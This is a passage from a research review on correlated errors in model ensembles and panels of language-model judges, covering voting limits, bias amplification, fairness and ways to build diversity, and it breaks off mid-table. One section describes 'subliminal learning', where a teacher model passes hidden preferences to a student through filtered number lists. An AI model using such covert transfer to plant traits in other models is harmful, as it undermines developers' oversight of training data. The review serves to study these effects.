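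The effects of shared training data are harder to isolate. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on the same small set of CIFAR-10 pictures. Two tree-based methods made similar errors, and so did two convolutional networks, a type designed for images. But the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other methods, so the similarity of errors depended on the learning method as well as the data. When the researchers fine-tuned language models on financial news, the correlations were more widespread. They attribute this to the models' similar design, though overlap in the text the models were originally trained on could have the same effect.

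Spiro found a hint that models pick up people's biases from text. Across five topics, the three models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, but −0.28 on questions resolved later. Five topics are too few for a firm conclusion.

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, could copy particular mistakes. These studies compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of distillation from the other causes. Undisclosed distillation might explain an odd result on Helm, where a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

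### Does a panel of judges beat one judge?

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and marks a model right when their answers match. The judge is 80% accurate, the model is 70% accurate, and both are wrong on 15% of questions. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge marks a wrong answer right on 9% of all questions. It also marks a right answer wrong on the 5% that only the model gets right. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 74%, four points too high. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

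*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for using a panel of models as judges. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge. The panel also showed less bias towards models from its own members' families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, set a harder test by comparing a panel with its best member. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tasks, the models judged how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses. Each task had 1,000 items.

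The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation in which the judges make the same kinds of error, but independently. The last column gives the panel's effective number of members.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best judge | Independent judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
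| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would achieve. Kohli sees no contradiction with Verga and colleagues' result, because a panel can outperform a typical judge without outperforming the best one. A developer also needs the right answers to identify the best judge, and may not have them.

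Hard items don't seem to explain most of the shortfall. The simulation allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, and on MNLI this accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall. A finer grouping of items raised the figure to 13.5%. But an item that people find easy may still be hard for a language model, so these figures probably understate the role of difficulty. When people were split on an item, a judge's "error" can also be a reasonable minority view. That objection applies less to RewardBench, which has fixed answers and gave the lowest effective number.

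Choosing judges from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the errors of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

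Some systems use a stricter rule than a majority vote. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a piece of database code only if every judge approves it. Unanimous verdicts are more reliable than split ones, but less reliable than they would be if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On the items where the nine disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

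### When every model is wrong

A vote can't produce an answer that no member gave. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The same limit applies to a router, which selects a model to answer each question.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this ceiling for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, so β was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The best model was right on 83.6%, so perfect selection among the models' answers would have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

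Chen points out that this ceiling can't be worked out from the correlations between pairs of models. The table shows why, using three models. In every row, each model is wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, but the way the three models' errors combine differs from row to row. The combinations listed in each row are equally common.

| Combinations that occur | Pairwise correlation | All three wrong | Majority right |
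|---|---|---|---|
| Every mix of right and wrong | 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| No model wrong, or any two wrong | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Any one model wrong, or all three wrong | 0 | 25% | 75% |

In the second row, at least one model is right on every question, yet the vote does worst. In the third row, the share of questions that at least one model gets right is lowest, yet the vote is as accurate as that share allows. So neither this share nor the pairwise correlations can predict how well a vote will do.

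Engineers often fill this gap with a standard statistical model. It assumes that a common factor makes some questions harder for every model, and that each model also has independent noise of its own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses it to calculate the error of a majority vote among infinitely many equally accurate models:

error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here a is each model's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. If each model is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the vote's accuracy approaches 77% as more models vote, instead of the 100% that the jury theorem predicts for independent voters.

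Even this calculation may be too optimistic. When Chen fitted the common-factor model to the maths results, it predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed figure. Some questions seem to make every model fail, in a way that pairwise correlations don't capture. A few faulty answer keys would have the same effect, and because all the models failed on only 17 problems, the size of the excess is uncertain.

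The format of the questions also matters. Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right when the options were given, but all the models were wrong on ten questions without them. One reason is that a model can guess the right option without knowing the answer.

### Why counting votes can't find the lone right answer

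In the Colombian law test, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively produce the right answer but that no unsupervised way of combining their answers recovers it.

However, the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge. Each question had four options, so a random guess is wrong three quarters of the time. The chance that 15 independent random guesses are all wrong is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, so at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

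Vote counts alone can't show when a minority of models is right. Suppose that on each of two questions, three models choose B and twelve choose C, but the correct answer is B on the first question and C on the second. Any rule that uses only the counts must treat the two questions alike, so it will get at least one wrong. Following the majority is sensible if the majority is usually right, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the minority is right.

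Models that choose the right option can win the vote as a minority if the wrong votes are split. If five of 15 models choose the right option and the other ten divide four, three and three, the right option wins. But when models in the Colombian test were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If nine of the ten wrong votes went to one option, it would win by nine votes to five.

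To do better, a system needs information beyond the vote counts. Chen tried to predict from the wording of a question which of 15 models to trust. On a mix of fairly easy questions, perfect selection would have added 4.4 percentage points to the best model's accuracy. Chen's first trained router captured about 9% of that gain, which was indistinguishable from zero, and two more powerful ones did worse than the best single model. A language model used as the router chose the best overall model every time.

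The models' answers may be a better guide than the question to which answer to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to choose among the answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The program used features such as how similar the answers were, how coherent their reasoning looked, and how accurate each model had been on that type of question. Its best version was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best of the three models and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, so the vote must have been 3.5 points less accurate than the best model. The method needed about 3,200 questions with known answers for training and validation, and the test covered only small models and 800 questions.

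Some tasks have an exact check. Running candidate programs against good tests, for example, can identify the one correct version among many, even if few models produced it.

### When a vote does help

A vote is most likely to beat its best member when the members are similarly accurate. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two weaker ones on yes-or-no questions, and all three err independently. If the weaker models are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, the majority reaches 92.8%. The weaker models outvote the strong one when they agree against it, and this improves accuracy only if

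(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p)

where p is the strong model's accuracy and q is that of each weaker one. For p = 90%, q must be above 75%. When the weaker models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence and q must be higher.

Chen's results are consistent with this. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Chen then chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared three answers from different models with three answers from the best one. The mixed answers were more accurate in all 60 splits of the data, by 1 to 5 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. On the maths problems, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

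The Fermi study found a similar limit for numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%, because about 91% of the variance in its errors was common to all its answers to the same question. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used one of the five. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model.

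Discussion among the models didn't add much either. When five copies of a model saw one another's estimates and revised their own twice, the spread of their answers fell by 93% but their shared error hardly changed, so agreement reached through discussion is a poor sign of accuracy. In a second set of runs, models that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved at least as much.

A vote is also useful when nobody knows which model is best. A lawyer who picked one of the 15 models in the Colombian test at random could expect an accuracy of 74.6%, about ten percentage points below the majority vote. Only four of the models did better than the vote. But a few hundred questions with known answers were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than every other model, and using it alone would have been cheaper and more accurate than asking all 15.

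## What does ensembling do to biases in shared training data?

Averaging several models removes the differences between them but leaves any bias they all learned from the same data. An ensemble can therefore give steadier answers than a single model and still be wrong in the same direction every time. A majority vote can strengthen a bias if most members share it.

### What averaging leaves and voting enlarges

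Suppose a lender's models estimate the chance that a loan applicant will repay. One applicant's true chance is 78%, but the training data understate repayment among people like her, so the models' estimates centre on 70%. Randomness in training scatters the estimates with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 95% of single-model estimates then fall between 60% and 80%, which includes the true chance. If the scatter is independent, the average of 25 models has a standard deviation of only 1 point, so it nearly always lies between 68% and 72%, below the true chance.

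Averaging lowers the expected squared error from 89 (64 from the bias and 25 from the scatter) to 65. A lender who retrained the ensemble several times would get almost the same answer each time, and might take that as a sign that the answer is right. But the ensemble almost never comes within 3 points of the truth, while a single model does about 14% of the time.

Majority voting can remove an applicant's chance of a fair decision when most of the models share a bias. Suppose three of five models reject everyone from her district and the other two judge them fairly. A lender who picked one model at random would treat her fairly 40% of the time, but a lender who used a majority vote would always reject her.

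A vote can also widen a gap between groups when the models' verdicts vary at random. Suppose each model independently approves a creditworthy applicant with a probability of 70% in one group and 40% in another. A majority of five approves 84% of the first group and 32% of the second, so the gap grows from 30 points to 52. If the second group's probability were 60%, a majority of five would widen the gap from 10 points to 15. But in that second case, the jury theorem implies that a majority of 101 models would approve nearly all creditworthy applicants in both groups.

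### Why resampling the same data rarely helps

Engineers sometimes train each ensemble member on a different random resample of the data. How much this reduces a bias depends on where the bias comes from.

Resampling barely changes the rate of systematic label errors. Suppose loan officers wrongly marked 30% of the creditworthy applicants from one district as bad risks. A resample with 1,000 of these applicants will usually contain between 27% and 33% wrong labels, so every member of the ensemble learns nearly the same bias. Random labelling mistakes probably do less harm, as the reward-model experiments suggest. The remedy for systematic errors is to have someone else relabel the data or to find out which loans people repaid.

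The second source is a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of those are men. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) trained 20 networks on these photographs to tell blond hair from dark. Combining the networks raised overall accuracy from 92.0% for a single network to 94.0%, and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%. The ensemble was still wrong about nearly four in five blond men. The networks had probably learned to use signs of a person's sex as a clue to hair colour.

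Resampling barely changes how useful that clue is, because a resample with 10,000 blond people would still contain about 600 men, give or take 50. Drawing blond men more often would weaken the clue, but someone must first notice the problem and know which photographs show blond men.

When the training data has fewer examples of one social group than another, ensembling can reduce some of the resulting errors but not all of them. An estimated repayment rate near 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points if it comes from 10,000 people, and 4 points if it comes from 100. Models may also differ more in how they treat the smaller group, because a few examples can change what they learn. Training models on resampled data and averaging their predictions can smooth out those differences. But if the 100 people in the data happen to repay 4 points less often than the rest of their group, the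 resamples centre on that lower figure, and so does the ensemble. Correcting this takes more data about the group.

### Do ensembles help the groups that single models serve worst?

In their main experiments, Ko and colleagues studied classes of pictures rather than groups of people. Using CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they found the ten classes on which a single network did best and the ten on which it did worst. They then combined 20 networks with the same design and training data. The table shows accuracy for two of the designs they tested.

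| Network and data | Ten best classes, single → ensemble | Ten worst classes, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 92.4% → 93.5% | 50.7% → 58.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 91.5% → 92.9% | 44.4% → 57.3% |
| ResNet50, TinyImageNet | 86.2% → 87.4% | 22.0% → 28.1% |
| VGG16, TinyImageNet | 89.2% → 90.3% | 26.2% → 38.7% |

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but the worst classes kept improving as the ensembles grew to as many as 50. Ko and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the networks. Two networks of the same design disagreed on about 8% of the pictures in the best CIFAR-100 classes and about 40% in the worst. Many errors in the worst classes were therefore specific to one network, and averaging could remove them.

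The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team chose the worst classes using the results of the single network that also served as the baseline. Another single network would probably have done a little better on those classes too. The hair-colour test avoids this problem, since the team didn't choose that group by its score.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, got a less encouraging result for groups of people. They trained 1,000 networks and combined them in ensembles of ten. Some networks predicted age, sex or race from face photographs in the FairFace collection, and others predicted whether a chest X-ray showed no disease. The team tested the face networks on FairFace and on a second collection, UTKFace.

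They measured unfairness in several ways, including the parity gap and the opportunity gap. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often the system predicts the favourable outcome. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people for whom that outcome is correct. In one test, the networks classified people in FairFace photographs as under 40 or as 40 and over, and one of these classes counted as the favourable outcome. Men received it more often than women.

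| System | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 79.4% | 17.3 points | 15.3 points |
| Ensemble of ten | 81.6% | 19.4 points | 17.1 points |
| Ensemble with separate thresholds | 81.8% | 17.6 points | 15.7 points |

Averaging made the system more accurate but less equal between men and women. Among people who should have received the favourable outcome, accuracy rose for men but stayed the same for women. However, about nine tenths of the ensemble's parity gap was already present in its individual models.

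The effect also varied by task. On FairFace, at least one measure of fairness changed significantly in four of the six combinations of target and group, and some gaps shrank. For example, when the networks predicted sex, the opportunity gap between age groups fell by 0.7 points. On the X-rays, where ensembles improved predictions only slightly, the changes in fairness were also small.

Schweighofer and colleagues also attribute the effect to disagreement between the networks, and they tested this with pictures of clothes. Each input contained two pictures, and the networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts. For one group the two pictures were identical. For the other they showed different items of the same type, so different networks could learn to rely on different pictures. Ensembling raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but the opportunity gap widened from 8.0 to 13.3 points because the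 group with two different pictures gained more. In a related test, replacing more of the second picture with random noise reduced the disagreement, and the effect shrank.

The two sets of results are compatible because an ensemble helps most where its members disagree. In Ko and colleagues' work, they disagreed mostly on the classes with the lowest accuracy, but with faces they could disagree most on the group that already had the advantage. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* tested older ensemble methods and reached the related conclusion that an ensemble's fairness depends on how its members' fairness combines. Engineers can't assume either outcome and have to measure the results for each group.

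The separate thresholds in the last row of the table are a correction known as Hardt post-processing. Normally a classifier predicts the favourable outcome when its probability exceeds 0.5. Here the engineer uses held-out data to choose a different threshold for each group, so that the gap falls to a chosen size, which in the table was the average gap of the single networks. The correction suited ensembles because their probabilities were better calibrated, which gave each group a clear best threshold. For single networks, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 gave similar accuracy. The team also tried giving some ensemble members more weight than others, but this didn't reliably help.

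The correction works only if the system knows each person's group, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Thresholds chosen on FairFace data didn't reduce the gaps on UTKFace to the target of 5 points. The method also depends on labels that correctly identify who deserves the favourable outcome. If loan officers wrongly marked people from one district as bad risks, closing the opportunity gap wouldn't help them, because they aren't labelled as creditworthy.

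### How generated training data can spread a bias

Models increasingly learn from data that other models wrote, which can give a whole ensemble the same bias even if the data show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
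2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same base model but without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's preferred animal, although it has seen only numbers. In one test, Feng and colleagues used about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. A student trained through the smallest possible low-rank adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time.

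*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA adapters. It was strongest at a medium adapter size and vanished when all the weights could change. It also depended on context. One student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when given no instruction, compared with 8.9% before training.

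Feng and colleagues dispute the result about adapter size. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. They also found that students without adapters could acquire the preference when trained on far more data. A developer who adds small adapters to one model to save compute when making ensemble members may therefore be using the method most open to this kind of influence.

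The transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They subtract the model's average internal activity under a neutral instruction from its average activity under the owl instruction:

v = average activity with the owl instruction − average activity with a neutral one

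Adding this "steering vector" v to the model's activity has much the same effect as giving it the instruction. It makes the model more likely to mention owls in answers about animals, and it changes which numbers the model writes in ways specific to that model. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning nearly the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents concepts differently, so learning the numbers doesn't necessarily give it that preference.

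Two tests support this. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They also found that, for one pair of models, a model's own steering vector made it worse at predicting the other model's numbers. However, Feng and colleagues did observe weak transfer between different base models.

If an ensemble's members share both a base model and a teacher, they will probably share the teacher's hidden preferences, which a majority vote could strengthen. Members with different base models should be less likely to share them, though these experiments didn't test ensembles. Different base models don't protect against a bias that is visible in the text. If a teacher's sample letters always address the engineer as a man, any model trained on them can learn to do the same.

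### Can statistics separate quality from a shared bias?

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove shared bias from a panel of language-model judges without knowing any of the right answers. They treat each judge's score as the result of an answer's hidden quality, random noise and one or more confounders, which are factors other than quality that influence several judges at once, such as the answer's length.

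Suppose eight judges all respond equally to quality, and four of them also favour long answers. Quality gives every pair a covariance of 4, and the preference for length adds 1 for each pair among the four. Quality alone would give every pair the same covariance, so the extra covariance among the four is evidence of a second influence.

The method looks for such patterns in three steps:

1. Calculate the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix. It shows how each pair of judges is related after allowing for all the others.
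2. Split it into two parts, Θ = S − L. S is mostly zeros and holds direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. L holds the patterns that a few hidden factors could produce.
3. Take the strongest factor in L as quality, and weight the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

This version suits numerical scores. A second version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then analyses how the scores of all three groups vary together, which can identify factors that remain ambiguous when judges are compared only in pairs.

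Afrin and Shihab proved that scores can't reveal shared error without further assumptions, and CARE depends on two. First, the judges must differ in how they respond to the confounder. If all eight favoured long answers equally, quality and length would raise every score in the same way and look like a single factor. Second, quality must be the strongest influence the judges share. This may fail when the answers are about equally good but vary greatly in length, and the method would then reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings.

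CARE was tested on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 models, which had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters each. On all six datasets with numerical scores, it had a lower error than the other methods. The largest reported reduction is 26.8% relative to a majority vote, on a dataset called UltraFeedback. A plain average was already much better than a majority vote there, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the plain average's. Over the six datasets, CARE reduced error by 5% to 33% relative to a plain average.

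One version of CARE or the other was the most accurate method on five of the other six datasets. On a dataset of summaries, the second version was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best rival method. But neither version was reliably best. On a dataset of preferences between online replies, the first version was right only 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the plain average and 69.5% for the second version. A developer without correct answers to check against would have trouble knowing which version to use.

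The factors that CARE found were at least plausible. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. CARE's scores also changed less than a plain average did when the researchers added fake citations or emojis to answers. It did less well against some meaningless answers designed to fool judges. It rejected every answer that was only a semicolon, but accepted 37% of those that were only the word "Solution".

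### When many institutions use similar models

A shared bias does more harm when many institutions rely on it. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the same 100,000 creditworthy applicants. If the lenders err independently, about 41,000 people are rejected at least once, but only about one is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model, they all reject the same 10,000 people, who get no loan at all. Each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases, so no lender would notice the difference in its own records.

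*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, examines what happens when all employers or lenders use the same algorithm. It shows that the average quality of decisions need not improve, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. This risk exists even without an unexpected shock, whereas critics had mostly worried that a shock could make a shared algorithm fail everywhere at once.

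In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use "outcome homogenization" to mean the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They tested whether shared components cause it. Systems with the same training data reliably produced more of it, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so a check that only compared groups could miss much of the harm. For systems built on the same pretrained model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model.

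*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind. It leaves other models of monoculture as an open question. Even when the total loss is small, it can fall on a few people whom every employer turns away.

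Ensembling can worsen the effects of biased data if every institution trains its ensemble on the same data. Suppose an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 78% applies to five lenders that all require an estimate of at least 75%. If each lender uses its own single model, with estimates scattered around 70%, each has a 16% chance of approving her, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. If each lender instead averages 25 models, the averaging removes most of the scatter, and all five will almost certainly reject her.

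## How can useful diversity be built in, and what does it cost?

The models in an ensemble make different mistakes only if they differ in something that causes mistakes. Changing the random seed changes little, so an ensemble whose models differ only in seed keeps most errors that come from the data or the design. Using different architectures or different versions of the input can remove more of the shared error, and an exact checker can catch mistakes that every model makes. Rewarding large networks for disagreeing usually makes the ensemble worse. A single better model can often reach the same accuracy as an ensemble with less compute.

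### What differs and what stays shared

| Source of diversity | What differs between members | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights, order of the data | Data, labels and architecture |
| Data subset | Which examples each member learns from | Faults that run through the whole dataset, architecture |
| Architecture | Which patterns a member learns easily | Data and labels |
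| Input representation | Which cues reach each member, such as edges or colours | Labels, and any misleading cue that survives in every version |
| Pretraining run | Starting weights and sample of general text | Usually the text collection and the later training labels |
| Kind of evidence | How a member judges an answer, such as by running a program | Mistakes in the description of the task |

Dividing the training data among models helped populations of models that trained on their own output, but random resampling made deep ensembles worse. Separate pretraining helped ensembles of reward models more than separate fine-tuning did, though it did not remove the patterns that every member had learned.

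An exact checker, such as a program that runs tests on code, doesn't learn from text, so it can reject an answer that every language model accepts, although it will miss any fault the tests don't cover. Human judges are less independent of the models if the models learned from similar people's labels. In a majority vote, nine models can outvote one exact checker, so an engineer should let the checker veto answers instead.

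Making members separately is not the same as making them differently. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, explain this with a model by Littlewood and Miller. Let θ_A be the chance that a system built by method A fails on a given input, and θ_B the same for method B. Then

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

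When two systems are built by the same method, the covariance is the variance in difficulty that makes separately written programs fail together, but it can be negative when the methods differ. Suppose half of all photographs are dark and the other half are blurred. Method A fails on 10% of the dark ones and none of the blurred ones, and method B does the reverse, so each fails on 5% overall. Two systems built by method A would both fail on 0.5% of photographs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A system built by method A and one built by method B would never fail on the same photograph.

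### Different inputs and different architectures

In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) gave one network the original picture and the others processed versions, such as its edges, a greyscale copy or a blurred copy. Noise does little damage to a blurred copy because blurring removes much of the noise.

They compared a cross-domain ensemble of eight such networks with an ordinary ensemble of eight on distorted ImageNet photographs. They scored errors relative to an old network, AlexNet, which scores 100. A single network scored 76.2, the ordinary ensemble 70.4 and the cross-domain ensemble 67.9. On undistorted photographs, the two ensembles had error rates of 21.5% and 21.6%, and they needed almost the same amount of computation to run.

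The difference was larger when an adversary altered the pictures. In a depth-estimation test, the strongest attack produced an error of 9.8 for a single network, 10.5 for the ordinary ensemble and 6.8 for the cross-domain one. A network trained against such attacks did far better, with an error of 2.7. Changing the input also has a limit, since surgical ink around a lesion would still be visible in a greyscale copy and probably in the edges.

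In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) trained a pool of networks with different architectures, either chosen at random or evolved by making small changes to promising ones. They then built the ensemble one network at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the ensemble's error on held-out data. For tests on distorted images, they selected networks using held-out data with other kinds of distortion.

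The table compares the evolved version with an ensemble that repeats one architecture ten times. The team chose that architecture by random search, using the same kind of held-out data.

| Data | One architecture, ten seeds | Ten selected networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% error | 9.4% error |
| CIFAR-10, heavily distorted | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.2% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, heavily distorted | 64.3% | 61.4% |
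| TinyImageNet | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| TinyImageNet, heavily distorted | 70.5% | 70.2% |

On the undistorted CIFAR images, an ensemble that repeated the best published architecture came within half a percentage point of the selected ensemble. In some tests, though, the selected networks were weaker on average than the repeated ones and still made a better ensemble, so variety did contribute.

Mixing architectures without such selection can easily fail. Rosales and colleagues formed all 364 possible groups of three from 14 image classifiers. Under majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member. When the team averaged the outputs instead, groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less, probably because most of a weak model's disagreements with strong ones are its own errors.

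### Why disagreement can't simply be added to the loss

Since disagreement lowers an ensemble's error when the members' average error stays the same, it seems natural to reward it during training. Jeffares and colleagues study the loss

loss = average error of the members − β × disagreement

When β is 0, each member trains on its own. When β is 1, this loss equals the ensemble's error by the ambiguity decomposition, so it appears to be the right loss to minimise.

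An example with two members shows what goes wrong. Let their mean prediction be f̄, with one member predicting f̄ + s and the other f̄ − s. Their average squared error is (f̄ − y)² + s² and their disagreement is s², so

loss = (f̄ − y)² + (1 − β)s²

If β is below 1, moving the members apart raises the loss. If β is 1, s has no effect, so when the true value is 10, predictions of 110 and −90 give the same loss as 11 and 9. If β is above 1, the loss falls without limit as s grows, and Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same happens with many other measures of error.

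Large opposite errors that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion". On ImageNet, they found that separate training was more accurate than joint training for all eight architectures tested, by 4 to 14 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks was 68.1% accurate when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

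Two further tests support this explanation. In jointly trained ensembles that predict numbers, subtracting a constant offset from each member typically removed about half the disagreement without changing the ensemble's predictions. Leaving out some members at random also raised the error sharply, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling each other. The problem appeared mostly when β was close to 1, so a mild reward for disagreement may be safe.

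Rewarding disagreement among an ensemble's members may be useless or harmful in large classifiers. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with different rewards or penalties for disagreement. Rewarding it improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement maintained or improved accuracy in about three quarters of the large-network ensembles.

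They attribute the harm to predictions that were already confident and correct. Suppose four members all give the right class a probability of 0.98. They can disagree much only if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.885, and the others can't make up the difference because probabilities can't exceed 1. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions, and most of the predictions that the reward changed would have been right without it. Predicted numbers have no such ceiling, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In some of the team's tests, the reward did help large networks that predicted numbers.

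### Disagreeing only where there are no labels

One way to avoid this harm is to make members agree on the labelled data and differ only on other data, as in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022).

In an example from Lee and colleagues, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can use either the animal or the background to tell the pictures apart. The unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background.

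| Picture | Label | Member that uses the animal | Member that uses the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | None | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | None | Camel | Cow |

Both members fit the labels perfectly. Ordinary training with different seeds might never produce both, because networks tend to rely on whichever feature is simplest.

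Lee and colleagues train one network with several output layers, called heads, which serve as the members. They penalise errors on the labelled pictures and mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled ones. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about another. If the four combinations are equally common, it is 0 for the two members in the table and 0.69 for two identical members. It is also 0.69 for two members that always give opposite answers. A simple reward for disagreement would favour that pair because they disagree as much as possible, even though both use the same feature.

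Averaging the two members would be a mistake, because the average would give a cow on sand equal chances of being a cow or a camel. The labelled pictures can't show which member is right, since both fit them. Choosing between them takes outside information, and here one correctly labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough. In the paper's method, a person labels the pictures on which the members disagree most, and the engineer keeps the most accurate member. Alternatively, a person can check which part of a picture each member relies on.

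The test used photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Each method used two members, and the selection used 16 labels.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary members, keeping the better one | 36.0% |
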